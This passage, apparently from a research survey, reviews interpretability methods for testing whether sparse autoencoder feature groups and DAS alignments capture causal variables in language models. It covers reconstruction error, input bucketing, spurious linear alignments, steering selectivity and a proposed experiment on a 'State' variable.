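When researchers edit features, they usually keep the reconstruction error from the base prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this because otherwise the measured effect combines the edit with the damage from removing the error. But the error may contain part of the variable. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reviews earlier work that found much of the error is predictable from the original activation, so it isn't just random noise.

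A swap from Dallas to Oakland may leave a trace of Texas in the dictionary's reconstruction error, and no feature group can remove it. To check, a researcher can run the swap twice, once keeping the error from the Dallas prompt and once also copying the error from the Oakland prompt. If only the second swap works, the group doesn't carry the whole variable. A third run that copies only the error would show whether the error changes the answer by itself.

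### From pairs of values to a map of failures

A handful of successful swaps can't show that a variable holds for every input, and an average score doesn't show where it fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) build a graph of the inputs that the model answers correctly, linking two inputs if swapping the hypothesized variable between them works in both directions. They then search for large sets, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

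GPT-2 small was first trained to compute "(A and B) or C", which it did with 99.7% accuracy. DAS seemed to find the final answer at an early location, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 78%. The graph showed why the score was intermediate. The location carried C, which matched the final answer in one bucket of inputs because "A and B" was always false there. Adding "A and B" to the causal model and repeating the procedure recovered the rest of the structure.

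In another test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten sentences about people filling containers with drinks, then had to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right sentence by its position. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The main bucket held mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last one, and the hypothesis usually failed for the other six. Sorting new inputs by position alone gave a bucket with 90% accuracy, while sorting them with a classifier based on dictionary features gave 98%. The features therefore helped predict where the variable holds, even though they weren't the variable itself.

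The third test returned to RAVEL and the language spoken in a city. In Llama-3.1-8B, the version of DAS trained to leave other attributes unchanged reached only 14.3% accuracy on held-out swaps. The graph had one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy, and a group of the remaining cities with very low accuracy.

The two high scores are weaker evidence than they look. Swapping between two English-speaking cities doesn't change the correct answer, so an intervention that does nothing also passes. Li and colleagues conclude that their method collapsed the language variable into a few clusters and failed on swaps between languages. Anyone using the method should therefore report results separately for swaps that change the correct answer.

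For State, buckets that each contain a single state would be a sign of this failure. A bucket containing cities from many states would be much better evidence that the group is a variable. If absorption makes the group miss Dallas, Dallas should have few links to cities in other states. The procedure takes a lot of compute, though, since 512 inputs require 261,632 swaps if every input serves as the source for every other.

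### Swaps that succeed through unrelated pathways

Even a perfect score may not mean that the model uses the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible alignment can match any network to any algorithm. One response is to allow only linear directions, as most researchers do, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't always enough.

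They consider a false hypothesis, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A language model may have one direction that separates men from women and another that controls the number of the verb, without any connection between them. A linear alignment can connect them:

$$h=h_b+\langle r,\;h_s-h_b\rangle\,w$$

The intervention takes the difference between the source and the base along $r$ and adds that multiple of $w$ to the base. In an invented example with two coordinates, the first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the second is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. The base prompt, about a man, is (−1, −1), and the source prompt, about a woman, is (1, −1). With $r=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$, the difference is 2 and the intervention moves the base to (1, 1), so the model produces a plural verb. The swap succeeds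 even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb's number.

In ordinary DAS the read and write directions are the same, which limits this trick. In the example, a single direction halfway between the two coordinates only moves the base to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. Sutter and colleagues therefore use a slightly more flexible alignment, which rotates the activation vector and then applies a linear map to two of its coordinates. With it, they found a strong effect of the subject's gender on the verb's number in Pythia-1B. Rotation alone was less effective.

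They then tested a plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B stores the carried 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. DAS had reached only 65% accuracy on this variable in the MIB benchmark. The more flexible alignment did much better, and three further checks raised doubts about what it had found:

- They trained the same alignment to make the carry change the answer by $n$ instead of 10. It succeeded with at least 96.6% accuracy for every $n$ from 1 to 9, though no sensible method of addition works this way.
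- They removed the two directions that the alignment had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%.
- They moved activations to many points in the plane of these two directions and recorded the answers. The prompts with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, and the answer changed along the other. When they did the same for real agreement between subject and verb, the prompts already lay in the region for their own answer.

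The check with other values of $n$ is the most damaging. If an alignment can also confirm nine false hypotheses, its success on the tenth is weak evidence. But the checks don't prove that the model has no carry variable. Sutter and colleagues accept that the model may represent the carry nonlinearly, and that a model may compensate when researchers remove directions it normally uses.

Testing on new examples doesn't solve the problem either. In another task, Llama-3.1-8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment to make the topic, entertainment or food, determine the sentiment. On nouns and adjectives held out of training, the swap made the target label 37 times more probable relative to the other label, on average.

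Researchers disagree about which of these interventions to reject. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, in which a swap combines a direction the model ignores with one that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction that later layers ignore is not reason enough alone to reject an intervention. Sutter and colleagues object instead that the two directions have no causal connection in the model.

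Sutter and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders could have the same problem, but they haven't tested this. The problem could arise because swapping a feature that is active on both prompts measures their difference along the feature's encoder direction and adds it along the decoder direction, and the two directions can differ. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations doesn't reward false connections, so they may be rare. The risk seems greater when a researcher trains a mask to select features by whether swaps succeed. Dictionaries with a frozen random encoder score well on RAVEL, which suggests that a mask can produce an effect by combining poor units.

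One practical safeguard is to test the intervention on consequences of the variable that were not used in training. If a group represents State, setting it to California should change the answers to questions about the capital, the largest city and the neighbouring states. A connection learned only from questions about capitals may well fail on the others.

### Changing one concept and leaving the others alone

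A variable also has to be separately adjustable. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using up to 382,884 sentences and varying how strongly the properties were correlated.

The features looked well separated when the researchers only observed them. Most responded to a single property, although each property was spread over many features, and simple classifiers needed at least ten features before adding more stopped helping much. The researchers then took the feature with the largest estimated effect on each value, such as "positive sentiment", and set it to five times its maximum activation. Classifiers on the model's last layer measured how every property changed. For feature $i$, selectivity compares the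 change in its own value with the total change in the values of other properties:

$$S_i=\frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_j|}$$

A perfectly selective feature would have an infinite score. With nearly uncorrelated training data, ordinary autoencoders had a mean score of 0.30 in Pythia-70M and 0.25 in Gemma-2-2B. The four properties have eleven values in total, so a score of 0.30 means a typical unrelated value changed by roughly 40% as much as the intended one. The highest scores were 0.89 in Pythia-70M and 1.16 in Gemma-2-2B.

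Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features together. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00). They conclude that features can act on separate parts of the activation space and still affect the same properties later in the model. So a researcher can't show that State and Language are separate variables just by showing that their groups share no features. Because the effects add, a researcher may be able to partly fix this by adding features that cancel a group's side effects, but Mueller and colleagues didn't test that.

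These results probably overstate the problem for feature groups. The researchers steered one feature at a time, although they had found that each property needs about ten. They also steered at five times the maximum activation, which often breaks the output in other experiments. And some side effects may reflect what the model has learned about text, such as a link between scientific subjects and neutral sentiment. But the study does show that independent control can't be inferred from how cleanly features respond to ordinary text.

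### A test for State

An experiment on State in one language model could add these requirements to the earlier comparison of dictionary sizes and seeds. The researcher would use half of the available cities to build 20 feature groups, one for each combination of four sizes and five seeds. Before testing, the researcher would fix each group, its value map and one setting rule, which copies the source activations without amplifying them.

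The test would use the other cities and new wordings, and cover all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. Each swap would come with three questions, about the state's capital, its largest city, and the county of the city in the prompt. Only the first two answers should change. This comes to 147,000 swaps, about three times the 44,596 interventions that Birardi and Paulo ran. Some further checks would show why a group fails:

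| Check | Required result | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Report each state separately, as source and as target | Every state works in both roles | The group covers only some values |
| Copy the group from Houston into a Dallas prompt | The capital and the county both stay the same | The group also carries the city |
| Take the state from an Oakland prompt and the type of question from one about largest cities | The Dallas prompt gives "Los Angeles" | The two variables interfere with each other |
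| Repeat any training with the capitals shuffled among the states | Swaps fail on new cities | The method can fit false hypotheses |
| Also copy the source's reconstruction error | Little improvement | Part of the variable lies outside the dictionary |

The researcher would run the same tests on masked neurons and on DAS, using the same training pairs, and would discard questions that the model gets wrong without intervention. If the model doesn't know a state's capital, the researcher would need to use a different question for that state or leave it out of the variable's range.

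If DAS passes and the feature groups fail, State is probably a variable in the network that these dictionaries don't represent well. If the neurons do as well as the features, the dictionary may still help people describe the group, but it doesn't improve control. If the result changes across seeds, success with one dictionary is weak evidence for the method. If every method fails, including DAS, the causal model may be wrong, and the network may get from Dallas to Austin without a single variable for the state.
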